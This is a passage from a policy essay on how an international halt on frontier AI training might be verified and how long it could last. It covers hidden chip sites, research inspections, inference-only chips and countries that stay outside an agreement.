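Better training methods make hidden sites more useful. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10,000 chips and several months to train, and the computation required falls to a third each year, the estimate MIRI uses. Training it in the same time would take about 3,300 chips after one year and 100 after a little over four. A satellite could recognise the original site, but the 100 chips would fit in a container. Lowering the legal limit at the same rate would keep the model illegal but would not make the container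 easier to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a method of enforcement stops working its "breaking point". They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, and tracking new chips and supervising known ones to hold up much better. If they are right, an agreement should begin while dangerous models still need large sites, and put as many chips as possible under supervision at the start.

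Developers can also get better results from a model after training it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model trained below a legal limit may perform like a more advanced one if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem on 10 per cent of its attempts has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20. Repeated attempts help most when the right answer is easy to recognise, as with a computer program that either works or doesn't. A limit on training alone would not prevent these gains, so inspectors would also have to supervise how people use existing models.

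### Checking research and looking inside companies

A lasting halt would have to slow the improvement in training methods, which would mean restricting research. In June 2026, Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, published a survey of 28 ways to check that researchers were complying. About half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of computers that small.

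Inspectors would have two advantages. A secret researcher would eventually need far more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. And only tens of thousands of people, by Scher's estimate, have the skills to advance frontier AI. He guesses that making such work a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

Eight of the 28 methods target secret projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering among the most effective. Governments could offer informants money and asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial crimes pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Pasechnik's defection shows how much one informant can reveal, though it came about 15 years after Biopreparat began.

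Twelve methods apply to companies that declare their work. They include resident auditors, like those the United States has stationed at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and AI systems that check a company's code for forbidden research. Five more concern the use of known chips. For instance, inspectors could search the code of each large training run for unfamiliar methods. A cheat who had made a discovery on a few hidden chips would then reveal it by using it in a large supervised data centre. The last three are meant to stop dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

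The list is weaker than its length suggests, because several items, such as educating researchers, are not really ways of checking anything, and lie detectors are unreliable. Scher says he is unsure how easily countries could verify such restrictions. He thinks the hardest challenge is data centres that inspectors don't know about. These would matter even more if AI systems could do AI research themselves, because a secret project would then need only chips, with no staff who might defect.

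Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think governments could begin without any new technology. Under their plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees and would have read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use, most of which companies already keep. This access would let inspectors enforce rules that nobody could check by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI systems may do research without supervision.

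One objection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that the companies already leak so much that this would change little. That seems to understate the risk, because full access is more useful than stealing some of the information, and a country with a secret project would benefit most. Better equipment could let companies reveal less. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that would combine special hardware in data centres with a jointly checked site where computers could test a country's claims without exposing the underlying data. But Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes such technology as still under development, and Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, find that the available methods vary in maturity.

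Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. That precedent is encouraging, but the visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty in 2023. Counting warheads is also easier than judging what a piece of software will do.

### How long a halt could last

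Catching a cheat helps only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how that time might shrink. In its main example, a leading country halts while a rival is six months behind. About four-fifths of the rival's progress has come from picking up the leader's methods, so the rival slows when the leader stops and would need 12 months to catch up by cheating.

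However, both countries keep adding chips during the halt, and their computing power doubles every six months. After two years, a rival that began to cheat would need only 5.7 months. The less time there is to respond, the more closely each country has to watch the other, and after about 19 months in the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to sign.

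Gan presents these figures as an illustration. They depend on assumptions about what each government values, so they are not a forecast. But the reasoning suggests that the AI Futures Project's plan, which includes a five-year pause from 2035, would need either much cheaper monitoring or a limit on the number of chips.

A Berkeley report of October 2026 proposes a limit of this kind. David Krueger, an AI researcher and co-author who worked on it with a team of 26, supports an indefinite international moratorium. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) explains that the report calls for a "hardwired" pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run only approved models. People could go on using AI, but a stolen or smuggled chip would not help anyone build a more advanced system. This would stop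 the growth in training power that drives Gan's clock.

Krueger says that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. Epoch AI has found a far smaller share, but it relied on public sources, whereas governments could demand sales records and search buildings. Even so, 0.1 per cent of 20.2 million is about 20,000 chips. If they performed like H100s and one government had them all, it could complete 10²⁴ calculations in a day and a half, or 10²⁶ in about five months. But the hidden chips would gradually wear out, and their owner would struggle to replace them.

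The locks on the new chips would also have to resist a government that possessed the chips and had years to work on them. Scher compares chips restricted to approved models with the software locks that film and music companies use to prevent copying, which have a poor record. Breaking the lock on a chip might let a country convert its whole supply, a larger gain than the single film that somebody gets by breaking a copy lock.

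### If some countries stay out

The most common objection to all these schemes is that a partial ban would give the lead to whoever ignored it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that if the United States alone stopped work on superintelligence, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Amodei said in February that he favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too, but wrote on 30 November that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first.

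Cheating on a ban does not always give a country a decisive advantage. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union then built a far larger arsenal without gaining such an advantage. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Superintelligence might give a cheating country a much greater advantage, and nobody knows whether nuclear weapons would deter a country that had it.

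A country that halts alone may also lose less of its lead than it seems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less to copy or steal. In Gan's example, this effect extends the leader's head start from six months to 12. It is a good reason to think a short American pause would be less dangerous than critics fear, but it can't justify a long one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts this. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume work as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

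Supporters of a ban also reply that most countries could not ignore it. The companies that make nearly all advanced AI chips, their memory and the machines that print them are based in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. A country outside the agreement would have great difficulty training a frontier model if those four governments refused to supply it. This argument is strong for nearly every country.

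It is weaker in the case of China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the existing chips, which an embargo would not remove. China also has its own chipmakers. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, notes that by 2024 the Chinese company SMIC could make fairly advanced AI chips without the best Dutch machines, although a large share of the chips were faulty. A long embargo would give China a strong reason to improve its chipmaking. The supplier states also include the United States, which has the leading AI companies, and the other three might be unwilling or unable to restrain it.

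China would therefore probably have to agree. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to sharply restrict trade to get a deal that binds both countries. This threat is more believable than a threat of military strikes, MIRI's last resort, and less likely to start a war. But China could restrict trade in return, and North Korea showed that a government may endure severe sanctions for a weapon it considers vital to its survival.

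Biology has no comparable group of suppliers. Many countries make fermenters and laboratory chemicals, and nearly all the companies in the 2023 test of DNA orders shipped the disguised fragments of influenza virus. A ban on mirror bacteria would have to rely mainly on scientists refusing to do the work and reporting anyone who tried. This is more realistic than it would be for AI because making mirror bacteria offers so little reward.
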